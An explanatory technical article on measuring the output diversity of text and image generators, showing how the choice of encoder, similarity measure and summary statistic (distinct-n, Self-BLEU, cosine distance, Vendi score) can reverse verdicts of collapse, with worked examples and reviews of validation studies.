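# How the choice of embedding or text statistic decides whether AI outputs count as diverse or collapsed

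## How a diversity score is computed

Output diversity is how much the outputs of a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, differ from one another, whether for one prompt or across many. Researchers measure it for several reasons. A person who asks for ten story ideas may get the same idea ten times. Researchers call this failure mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable answers. If many people write with the same few models, their texts may also become more alike than earlier human writing was. This would be homogenization, a loss of diversity relative to some stated comparison. Developers also train models partly on text that other models wrote, and repetition in that text can carry over to the new models.

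Any claim that AI outputs are diverse or collapsed needs a score, and there are many ways to compute one. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 21 measures of a single broad type and found that papers use the same name for different calculations. For example, "Remote-Clique" is a sum of distances in one paper and an average in another. The measures can also disagree about the same texts, so a claim that a model's outputs have collapsed is incomplete without the method used to compute the score.

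### Four choices

Computing a diversity score requires deciding which outputs to sample, how to represent each one, how to compare two of them, and how to combine all the comparisons into one number.

The way outputs are sampled and grouped determines what a diversity score measures. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of language models on marketing tasks, uses ten completions per prompt, scores each group of ten, and averages over prompts. Pooling the outputs of all prompts would also measure differences between prompts. A model that gave a different fixed reply to each of a hundred prompts would score high on the pooled outputs but zero within every prompt.

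The representation can be a list of words, a string of grammatical categories, a label, or an embedding. An embedding is a vector, often several hundred numbers long, that a trained network called an encoder produces for a text or an image. Word lists are naturally compared by overlap. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The summary is most often a plain average over pairs.

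One can change the middle two choices and keep the rest fixed. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) does this for stories. It averages the distance over all pairs three times, using sentence embeddings, sets of words, and pairs of adjacent parts of speech, and calls the results semantic, lexical and syntactic diversity. These labels reflect a distinction between form, which is how something is said (wording, syntax, layout), and content, which is what is said (the idea, claim or method). *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) sorts existing metrics the same way, with lexical and syntactic measures under form and embedding measures under content. However, it is doubtful whether an embedding isolates content.

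### The formulas, tried on six sentences

Suppose a prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and we have two invented groups of three outputs. The template trio uses the same sentence frame for three different ideas: "time is a river", "time is a thief", "time is a weaver". The river trio expresses one idea in different wordings: "time is a river", "hours flow like water", "our days stream past".

**Distinct-n** is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of words. It comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), a paper on early chatbots that kept answering "I don't know". The template trio has 12 words, of which 6 are different, so distinct-1 is 6/12 = 0.50. It has 5 different word pairs, so distinct-2 is 5/12 = 0.42. Many later users divide by the number of n-grams instead, which makes distinct-2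 5/9 here. The score can fall as the sample grows, even when the added text contains a new idea. Adding "time is a judge" to the trio lowers distinct-1 to 7/16 = 0.44.

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a toolkit for testing text generators, introduced **Self-BLEU**. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that takes the geometric mean of the shares of a sentence's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts, with a penalty for short sentences. Self-BLEU scores each output using all the others as references, then averages the results, so a higher value means less diversity. In "time is a river", 3 of 4 words and 2 of 3 word pairs recur elsewhere in the template trio. If the researcher counts n-grams up to length two, the sentence scores √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71, as do the other two, which makes the trio fairly repetitive. If the researcher counts n-grams up to length four,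 the trio scores 0, or perfectly diverse, because no whole sentence recurs.

**Mean pairwise cosine distance** is the average of 1 minus the cosine over all pairs of the n outputs:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over pairs i < j

Here eᵢ is the vector for output i. An encoder would normally produce the vectors, but word counts are enough for a calculation by hand. Any two sentences in the template trio share 3 of their 4 words, so their cosine is 3/4 and D = 0.25.

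The **Vendi score** needs the idea of an effective number first. If a set falls into classes with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. It is the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy. Two classes at 50% each give 2; shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, extended this to sets without any classes. Write the similarity of every pair of outputs into an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λᵢ of the result are non-negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares:

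Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common.

When every pair has the same similarity s, each row of K adds up to 1 + (n − 1)s, so K/n has one eigenvalue of (1 + (n − 1)s)/n. The other n − 1 eigenvalues are all (1 − s)/n. For the template trio, with n = 3 and s = 0.75, the eigenvalues are 0.833, 0.083 and 0.083, and the Vendi score is 1.76.

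| Measure | Template trio (three ideas) | River trio (one idea) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Self-BLEU, up to word pairs (lower is more diverse) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Mean pairwise distance, word counts | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Vendi score, word counts | 1.76 | 3.00 |
| Vendi score, idea labels | 3.00 | 1.00 |

For the last row, two outputs have similarity 1 if they express the same idea and 0 otherwise. The formula and the sentences are the same as in the row above, but the ranking reverses.

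### What the summary adds

An average over pairs of outputs doesn't show how the similarities are arranged. If ten outputs form five pairs of exact duplicates, and the different pairs have nothing in common, the mean pairwise distance is 0.89, which suggests high diversity, but the Vendi score is only 5. If the same average similarity were spread evenly over all pairs of outputs, the Vendi score would be about 9.6, the maximum for that average. Friedman and Dieng found a similar discrepancy among models that generate molecules. Average dissimilarity ranked one model among the most diverse, but the Vendi score ranked it last because its molecules included clusters of identical or nearly identical copies.

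An effective number can hide how dominant the largest class is. One class at 85% with six more at 2.5% each has an effective number of 2.0, the same as two equal classes, so reports should also give the largest class's share. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) adds a parameter q that sets the weight of rare items. For shares of 90% and 10%, q = 0 counts the classes and gives 2, q = 1 gives the ordinary effective number of 1.38, and infinite q depends only on the most common class and gives 1.11. The paper recommends q between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite q for detecting duplicates.

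The choice of statistic used to summarize the embeddings can by itself reverse a verdict on diversity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected metaphors on twelve topics from fifteen language models. "Time" was the least diverse topic by average similarity within each model, but the most or second most diverse by two measures of how many directions the embeddings scatter in. The responses were close together, mostly around the river metaphor, and their small deviations pointed in many different directions. The two direction measures rescale the scatter before counting directions, so they ignore its size.

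Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested the summary step more systematically. They built datasets of 10,000 items in which they varied the number of categories (variety), the evenness of their sizes (balance) or the distance between them (disparity), and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. No measure responded to only one of the three properties. On Wikipedia sentences, the rank correlation for mean pairwise distance was only about half what it was on simulated points. The Vendi score averaged 0.77, and a measure based on a graph of distances averaged 0.88. The researchers advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. However, its weaknesses changed with the encoder, so the embeddings may be partly responsible. Ranking Wikipedia topics correctly also doesn't show that people would agree with the scores, which would need to be tested with human judges.

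### The encoder's usual level of similarity

If ten outputs all have the same pairwise similarity s, then at s = 0.8 the eigenvalues are 0.82 and nine times 0.02, and the Vendi score is about 2.4. At s = 0.1 they are 0.19 and nine times 0.09, and the score is about 9.6. A similarity of 0.8 may reflect the encoder more than the texts, so these scores don't necessarily mean that the first set contains two or three different things and the second nearly ten.

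*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the mean cosine between random pairs of sentences under nineteen encoders. The right-hand column below gives the formula's result for ten items at four of those averages, under the simplifying assumption that all pairs are equally similar.

| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Vendi score of ten such sentences |
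|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 9.99 |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 7.5 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 1.03 |

Ten unrelated sentences can count as ten things or as one, depending on the embedding. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was not trained to compare sentences, is an extreme case, with a single coordinate holding 41% of the variance in its vectors. E5-large is a purpose-built encoder, and its developers say on its Hugging Face page that cosines between about 0.7 and 1.0 are expected. Their training objective divides each cosine by a temperature of 0.01 before comparing it with others, so tiny differences are enough to tell a good match from a bad one, and nothing pushes the cosines of unrelated texts down towards 0.

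Such an encoder can still rank pairs well. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six encoders over 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six encoders' rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but their cosine values differed widely. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across encoders. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another.

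A fixed threshold such as 0.8, or an absolute diversity score, can be interpreted only if the encoder is known. Comparing two models under one encoder is safer, but the result can still depend on the encoder. If two encoders differ only in how they stretch the similarity scale, they give the same answer about which of two pairs is closer, but their averages can still rank sets of texts differently. For example, a set with a few near-duplicates and many distant pairs may score as more diverse than a set of moderately similar pairs under one encoder and less diverse under the other. To make scores comparable, Tacheny fits an increasing curve from cosine to human rating for each encoder. This reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to under 0.08. On two datasets that people had rated under other instructions, the encoders' scores stayed comparable with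 one another, but the calibrated values no longer matched the ratings.

### Differences kept and differences discarded

A change that the representation discards cannot alter the score, a property called invariance. For example, replacing "thief" with "weaver" in a set of sentences does not change a syntactic score. Every difference that the representation keeps adds to the score, whether or not anyone cares about it, and this causes as much trouble.

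Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in their paper on the software package *emb-diversity*, give an example of how an encoder can discard differences between texts. They compared essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. Under an encoder for meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the models' essays. Under an encoder for style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the models' essays. A researcher who used only the style encoder would therefore conclude that the models' essays were much less diverse, while one who used only the meaning encoder would find almost no difference, at least as far as that encoder can separate meanings.

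The same package includes an example of a score that counts unwanted differences. Its developers divided a fixed list of 327 sentences among two to five speakers and embedded the recordings with a network for recognising voices. The Vendi score rose with the number of speakers, as it should, from 12.6 with two to 26.5 with five. But these scores are far higher than the number of speakers, presumably because the network keeps differences between recordings that have nothing to do with who is talking. Something similar happens with text in Friedman and Dieng's captions, where five people each described the same photograph. Under a similarity built on shared n-grams, the five captions had an average Vendi score of 4.88 out of a possible 5, so descriptions of one scene counted as almost completely dissimilar.

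The choice of encoder also matters for images. Friedman and Dieng found that photographs of cats varied mainly by breed under Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and mainly by lightness and colour under raw pixel values. How much the encoder changes real rankings of image models has to be measured. Random noise can score very well, and Friedman and Dieng's warning about their own score applies to all these cases: an over-sensitive similarity function makes every set appear diverse, and an insensitive one makes none appear diverse.

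### One idea in many wordings

*Creativity Benchmark* interprets a higher mean distance as a sign that a model explored a broader set of ideas. To see what that inference requires, sort the pairs of outputs into those that express the same idea and those that express different ideas. Let p be the chance that two outputs drawn at random share an idea. Then

D = p × (mean distance of same-idea pairs) + (1 − p) × (mean distance of different-idea pairs)

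This example compares two models using invented numbers. Model A uses five ideas equally often and words each one almost the same way every time. The average distance between its outputs is 0.15 within an idea and 0.30 between ideas. In a large sample, p is 1/5, so D = 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.27. Model B has one idea and rewords it freely, with an average distance of 0.28 between outputs. Every pair shares that idea, so D = 0.28, which is higher than Model A's score.

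The margin is small, but the formula shows that the problem does not depend on these particular numbers. The number of ideas affects the score only through p, which soon gets close to zero as ideas are added. If Model A had fifty ideas instead of five, its score would rise only from 0.27 to 0.297. Model B could overtake it again by using more synonyms to raise its average distance to 0.30, without adding a new idea. A better summary statistic, such as the Vendi score, does not help. For a hundred outputs from each model, with Model B's distances all equal, the Vendi score is 4.9 for Model A and 6.4 for Model B. The problem is that the representation mixes wording with ideas, and no later step can separate them.

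The invented distance of 0.30 is realistic. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, or a distance of 0.28 to 0.30, between responses that gave different ideas for the same prompt. They also found that rewording a prompt considerably raised the diversity of the embeddings but did not significantly raise the number of ideas. The opposite error is as easy to construct. If a model puts five ideas into one rigid sentence frame, with distances of 0.02 within an idea and 0.10 between ideas, D is 0.084, and the model looks collapsed even though it has as many ideas as Model A.

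Model B's problem can be called *behavioural collapse*, which means that outputs fall into few classes under the distinction that matters for the task, however varied their surface. Applying this definition requires specifying the distinction. For metaphors about time, it might be what time is compared to; for a mathematics problem, the method of solution; for a request to name a city, the city itself; and for code, what the program does when it runs. A set can be collapsed under one distinction but not another, and sometimes it should be. A hundred correct solutions to an equation should all reach the same answer, but if they also use the same method, they won't help a student who wants to see alternatives. Distances between embeddings may not detect this lack of variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that they did not reliably capture differences of approach under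 any of the four encoders it compared.

Once the distinction has a name, one can assign each output to a class and compute the effective number of classes directly. The labels may come from people, from a language model acting as judge, or from running the program. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) includes such a measure. A classifier trained on human annotations predicts whether two outputs are functionally equivalent, and the score is the number of equivalence classes. With labels, sensitivity depends on how broad the classes are. The river trio counts as three ideas if "river", "stream" and "flowing water" are separate classes, but as one if all metaphors of motion share a class, and perhaps many other sets would then count as one idea too.

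## Testing text diversity metrics against human judgment

Testing a metric on sets of texts whose diversity is known can show whether it responds to ideas or only to wording. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. They produced many small sets of texts, controlled one aspect of each set's diversity, and calculated the rank correlation between the level they had set and each metric's scores. The texts were endings for short stories, replies to Reddit comments, and sentences completed from their first three words.

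### Changing the wording

The first test mainly varied form. A language model wrote ten responses per set at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, with higher temperatures making it pick less likely words more often. Distinct-n had the highest or joint highest correlation with temperature on all three tasks (0.76, 0.89 and 0.91). Human ratings of diversity correlated less strongly (0.69, 0.81 and 0.79), as did Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained to compare sentences (0.65, 0.80 and 0.74).

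People may have done worse because temperature adds few ideas. At 0.25, the model ended a story about a fire next door with "It was a fire" again and again. At 1.1, it also produced "It turned out to be a mechanic", which uses new words but makes no sense. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly affects form. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, similarly found that in stories by six open models, a higher temperature increased the variety of words but had no consistent effect on an embedding measure of content. A researcher who tested metrics only by changing the temperature would therefore choose distinct-n, even if the goal was to measure ideas.

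### Changing the content

For the second test, each crowd worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times, keeping the content but changing the wording. In answer to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a varied set included "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", while a reworded set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Each task had 100 sets of each type.

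The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the type of set. BERT-STS is a network trained on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. BERTScore compares two texts by matching the embeddings of their words. The three right-hand columns come from a later sample in which the two types of set had similar distinct-n scores.

| Measure | Stories | Replies | Prompts | Stories, balanced | Replies, balanced | Prompts, balanced |
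|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| N-gram cosine | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| BERT-STS | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Because half the sets are of each type, even a metric that separated the two types perfectly, with no ties, would have a correlation of 0.87, not 1. The human raters were therefore close to the maximum on story endings. With the best possible cut-off, their ratings identified 95% of those sets correctly, compared with 90% for Sentence-BERT and 77% for distinct-n. On replies, their ratings identified only 81% correctly, so human ratings are not a perfect standard.

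Distinct-n did better than chance in the first three columns because the workers had not kept form constant. Five different ideas usually need more different words than five versions of one idea. To remove this clue, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets, sorted them by distinct-n, divided them into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of both types from each group. This left 3,000 sets in which distinct-n had almost no correlation with content. On these sets, Sentence-BERT's correlation was 0.63 for stories, 0.53 for replies and 0.73 for prompts, compared with 0.75, 0.68 and 0.80 on the full collection. It still detected repeated ideas fairly well, but part of its earlier success probably came from differences in wording.

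The balanced sample equalises only distinct-n, and the n-gram cosine still correlated with content at 0.28 on prompts, so some differences in form remained. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also reports that the reworded sets often paraphrase dramatic endings, which are harder for a language model to predict than ordinary ones. This would distort the paper's proposed metric, which is based on how predictable each text is to a language model, but it is less clear that it would affect an embedding. On the full set of prompt completions, Sentence-BERT's correlation of 0.796 was still higher than the new metric's 0.729.

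A more basic limitation is that the test compares extremes. Five versions of one idea are easier to tell apart from five different ideas than from a set with two or three ideas. Real outputs often fall between these extremes, and these correlations don't show how well a metric would rank them.

### Getting useful ratings from people

In a pilot study, Tevet and Berant found that people gave varied sets low diversity ratings if the texts were of low quality. They therefore asked raters to judge the quality of one response first, and then to ignore quality when rating diversity on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters also had to write their own response to the prompt, to ensure they had read it. Ten people rated each set.

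Rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of every pair and averaging. In the temperature test on replies, the correlation was 0.81 for whole-set ratings and 0.74 for pairwise ratings, which cost about three times as much. Asking specifically about content made little difference. When raters considered only form, their scores still correlated with the type of content at 0.56 on replies, so people may also find it hard to separate form from content.

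Quality may still influence human ratings of diversity in newer work. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three evaluators rated the diversity of sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts. The stories came from three models, each trained for diversity in a different way. One model did worse relative to the others in the human ratings than in the automated scores, and the researchers suggest that weak individual stories may have lowered its rating. Their own learned diversity score matched the human ranking better than cosine distance did, but with only three models to rank, this is weak evidence for preferring it.

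### Shuffled words and grammatical nonsense

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve metrics on a task in which models write sensible sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They replaced some of the sentences in sets of four with paraphrases. They also made damaged sets by shuffling words or asking for grammatical sentences that made no sense. The table shows average scores for sentences by GPT-4-turbo. Higher numbers mean more diversity in both columns because the researchers reversed Self-BLEU.

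| Set of four sentences | Self-BLEU, reversed | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.5 | 26.8 |
| Three versions of one sentence, plus another | 63.3 | 17.5 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 81.0 | 42.0 |
| Nouns and pronouns shuffled | 89.1 | 28.8 |
| All words shuffled | 96.8 | 27.6 |

Sentences with their words shuffled had the highest Self-BLEU diversity score, because shuffled text rarely repeats a three-word sequence. Shuffling the words hardly changed the embedding score. Grammatical nonsense had a much higher embedding score than the original sentences, but about the same Self-BLEU score. Both scores can be interpreted only after checking that the texts make sense.

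Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the diversity of each set, then counted how often a metric ranked the same set in a pair as more diverse. On intact sentences by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o 73.5% of the time and a Vendi score on embeddings agreed 80.2% of the time. On damaged sentences, Self-BLEU's agreement fell to 27.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the Vendi score's was 81.1%. But when models had to explain why a statement made no sense, the two metrics were almost level, at 77.3% and 77.4%.

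These figures measure agreement with a language model, which limits what they show about human judgment. Five trained annotators compared 70 pairs of sets, and on average GPT-4o agreed with each of them 80.6% of the time. If that figure and the Vendi score's 80.2% held on the same pairs, the Vendi score could agree with a human annotator anywhere from 61% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on whether its errors coincided with GPT-4o's. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45. (Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.)

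The 70 pairs also contained only intact sentences, so people never checked the damaged sets, where the metrics differed most. The researchers told GPT-4o not to treat nonsense as diversity, so a metric that rated nonsense as diverse was bound to score badly. That rule is reasonable, but it means the results partly reflect the researchers' definition of diversity. They also excluded pairs whose two sets GPT-4o had rated within half a point of each other, which removed many of the hard cases. They used only one encoder, SimCSE.

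A metric can agree closely with GPT-4o and still miscount ideas. Chamfer distance, which averages each sentence's distance from its nearest neighbour, was among the best metrics overall. But sets with two versions each of two sentences scored 3.1, while sets with three versions of one sentence and one of another scored 9.5. If each original sentence counts as an idea, the effective numbers of ideas are 2.0 and 1.75, so the first sets should have scored higher. They scored low because every sentence in them has a near-duplicate, which makes all the nearest-neighbour distances small.

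### Redundant scores and text length

Reporting many n-gram metrics can make a finding look better supported than it is, because the metrics are often correlated. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared such metrics on news summaries by six language models. One was a compression ratio, the size of the combined texts divided by their size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. This ratio correlated moderately or strongly with most of the other n-gram metrics. It correlated only weakly with Self-BLEU and moderately with a count of four-word sequences that recur in other outputs. The researchers recommend reporting these three metrics, along with a compression ratio for parts of speech.

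Correlations between metrics show which ones are redundant, but not which ones are valid. The researchers collected no human judgments of diversity, but they found that text length can determine the result. The table shows some scores for one collection of news articles, before and after the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article.

| Source | Average words | Compression ratio | Ratio at equal length | BERTScore similarity |
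|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.62 | 2.27 | 0.696 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 0.686 |
| Human summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 0.684 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 0.694 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 | 0.689 |

Full articles appear much more repetitive than their opening sentences, but the difference disappears when the texts are cut to equal length. The ranking of models also changes: StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, had the highest ratio before the cut, and Llama-2 had the highest after it.

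When texts were cut to equal length, all the human texts in this collection scored more diverse than all the models' summaries, though the gap with GPT-4 was tiny. In a second collection, GPT-4 and another model scored slightly more diverse than the human summaries. Cutting also hides any repetition near the end of a text, and adding a new model can mean recalculating all the other scores.

BERTScore did not separate human from model summaries. In the first collection it ranged from 0.683 to 0.696 for human texts and from 0.667 to 0.702 for model texts, and after the cut it barely varied. The researchers consider it of little use. But the summaries were about different articles, each of which largely fixed what its summary had to say, so a measure of content might correctly find no difference. BERTScore did find a difference in a collection of stories, where average similarity was 0.604 for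 people writing alone, 0.613 for people using GPT-3 and 0.631 for people using InstructGPT.

### Different measures, different findings

Guo and colleagues measured diversity in words, sentence structure and content separately, using unique n-grams for words, a comparison of grammatical trees for structure, and average Sentence-BERT distance for content. Across six models and five writing tasks, the word measure correlated at −0.14 with the content measure and 0.13 with the structure measure. The structure and content measures correlated more strongly, at 0.55.

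These low correlations can change what a study concludes about training. Models trained to follow instructions used more varied words in stories than their base models did, but less varied structures and, to a smaller extent, less varied content. A study that counted only n-grams would conclude that this training made stories more diverse. In OLMo, one model whose training stages could be examined separately, fine-tuning on example responses changed little, but the preference tuning that followed made words more varied and structures less varied.

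The word measure also gave an extremely high score to OLMo near the start of its training, when the model produced random words. It also rose with model size, whereas the content measure stayed about the same. Models scored lower than human writers on all three measures for stories, but higher on words and content for everyday dialogue. The researchers attribute the higher dialogue scores to the human dialogues being simple conversations for learners of English.

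Their content measure compares texts written for different prompts, with one output per prompt, so it measures how widely a model's outputs range over topics, not whether the model repeats an idea when asked the same question twice. Tevet and Berant's tests support Sentence-BERT only as a measure of repetition within small sets of short answers.

### Why an embedding mixes form with content

A sentence encoder typically learns from pairs of texts. Training moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart. Matching texts usually share words, topic and style as well as meaning, and the encoder can use any of these to find the match, so the objective doesn't require it to separate meaning from wording.

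This shortcut is less useful on PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Parupudi tested ten encoders, most of them built for comparing sentences and all with well-spread vectors. The average rank correlation between their cosine similarities and human labels was 0.59 on ordinary question pairs but only 0.24 on PAWS. Two sentences can describe different events and still have very similar embeddings, which fits the small effect of shuffled nouns in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

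The geometry of the vectors can cause further errors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examined the vectors that three language models compute for words in a sentence. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. A single cosine is hard to interpret without this baseline, so Ethayarajh subtracted it from each score. But subtracting the same number from every score cannot change which of two models looks more diverse.

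The ranking itself can be wrong when a few coordinates dominate the cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, but without the first coordinate it is 0. A first coordinate that is 10 for every text only raises the general level of similarity, but one that varies a lot between texts also determines which ones count as similar.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few coordinates can dominate the cosine similarity between word vectors from four language models. In two layers of XLNet, one of 768 coordinates contributed over 99% of the average cosine between random words. In one layer of BERT, similarities recomputed without a single coordinate explained only 5% of the variation in the original ones. The dominant coordinates mostly tracked punctuation and a word's position in the text. Rescaling every coordinate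 to the same mean and spread brought cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity.

In some models, training doesn't determine the cosines. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying matching coordinates of two vectors and adding the results. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Tripling the first coordinate of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves all predictions unchanged but raises the items' cosine to 0.8. Both versions are equally good solutions under one common form of training, which makes the cosine arbitrary, although another form has a unique solution. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but do not demonstrate them.

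*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, as it does for many sentence encoders. This rules out stretching one coordinate, which would normally change the lengths. The proof overlooks some special cases. For example, if both items above start at length 1, stretching the first coordinate and shrinking the second can keep both lengths at 1 while raising the cosine from 0 to 0.5. No such change is possible with many items pointing in varied directions, so the cosine is well defined for most practical purposes, though the reply doesn't show that it measures ideas.

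### Whether newer encoders have the same problems

Encoders trained to compare sentences largely avoid the problem of dominant coordinates. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures. On the ten encoders with well-spread vectors, the best alternative improved the correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. On the other nine, most of which were language models not trained to compare sentences, it improved the correlation by 0.055.

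For those nine encoders, removing the ten directions with the most variation raised cosine's average correlation from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions made little difference. The same correction slightly lowered accuracy for the well-spread encoders, so researchers should not apply it automatically.

High similarity between unrelated texts has proved more persistent. E5-large gives unrelated texts high similarity scores even without a dominant coordinate. E5-Mistral, a much larger encoder from 2024, has an average cosine similarity of 0.41 for random pairs. It also has dominant coordinates, even though it was trained for cosine comparisons. An encoder's purpose or size is therefore not enough to predict its geometry.

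The newest encoders in Parupudi's comparison date from 2024, so its results may not hold for those released in 2025 and 2026. Researchers can check whether a new encoder's embeddings are well spread by measuring the average cosine of random pairs and the share of variation in the largest coordinate. These measurements won't show whether the encoder confuses wording with ideas, because the well-spread encoders also did poorly on PAWS. To check for that confusion, researchers need a test like Tevet and Berant's, with reworded versions of one idea and different ideas in similar words, preferably on the kind of text they want to study.

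## One image model ranked by nine image encoders

Image encoders can disagree about diversity just as text encoders can. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared two settings of one image generator. One setting made the images within each class look much more alike. Under several encoders, including the standard one at the time, this setting scored as more diverse than the other.

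### One model at two settings

The generator, DiT-XL-2, is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. It was trained on ImageNet, which contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "great white shark" and "volcano". The user names a class, and the model produces an image of it.

A technique called classifier-free guidance makes the images more typical of their class. At each step the model makes one prediction with the class label (c) and one without it (u), then combines them:

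prediction = u + w × (c − u)

Suppose a model predicts 0.4 for some value without the class label and 0.5 with it. A guidance scale w of 1.5 gives 0.55, and a scale of 4 gives 0.80. Strong guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the class, which tends to make images more convincing but less varied.

Stein and colleagues used guidance scales of 1.5 and 4, so both sets of images had some guidance. They looked at samples and judged that the stronger guidance had clearly reduced the variety within each class. No panel of people rated the variety, but one would expect this reduction from the formula, and the difference was visible at a glance.

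### What the encoders respond to

The table describes eight of the study's nine encoders and shows which parts of an image most affected each encoder's comparison of generated and real images.

| Encoder | Training task | Most influential parts of an image |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Sorting photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes | Whatever matched its top class prediction, often one object |
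| ConvNeXt | Sorting photographs into a larger set of ImageNet classes | Similar to Inception |
| SwAV | Putting altered copies of an image in the same cluster | Similar to the two classifiers, often missing important features |
| SimCLRv2 | Matching heavily altered copies of an image and separating different images | Often missed important features |
| CLIP | Matching images with their captions | A few main objects, such as eyes, lips or beds |
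| DINOv2 | Predicting one network's vector for an image from another network's vector for a different view of it | The overall structure as well as the main objects |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches of an image | Textures and shapes all over the image |
| data2vec | Predicting the vectors of a full image from a partly hidden copy | Textures and shapes all over the image |

The ninth, DreamSim, combines three encoders that its developers adjusted to match people's judgments of which images look similar. Stein and colleagues did not make heatmaps for it or include it in their tables of diversity scores.

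The training task partly explains these differences. Training an encoder to match an image with a recoloured copy encourages it to discard colour. Captions rarely mention fine texture, so CLIP's training does little to preserve it. Inception's training requires only enough information to name the class. Because ImageNet's classes are mostly objects and animals, the regions Inception relied on most in photographs of faces were usually outside the face.

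The right-hand column is based on heatmaps made with a method from *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022). The method adds one image to a set of 49,999 and calculates which regions of that image most affect the distance between the set and a set of real images. Reading the heatmaps takes some judgment. Both extremes of the colour scale can mark an influential region, and Stein and colleagues reversed the colours for four encoders because the result seemed to make more sense. The heatmaps show which regions affect the distance from real images, which is not the same as a diversity score.

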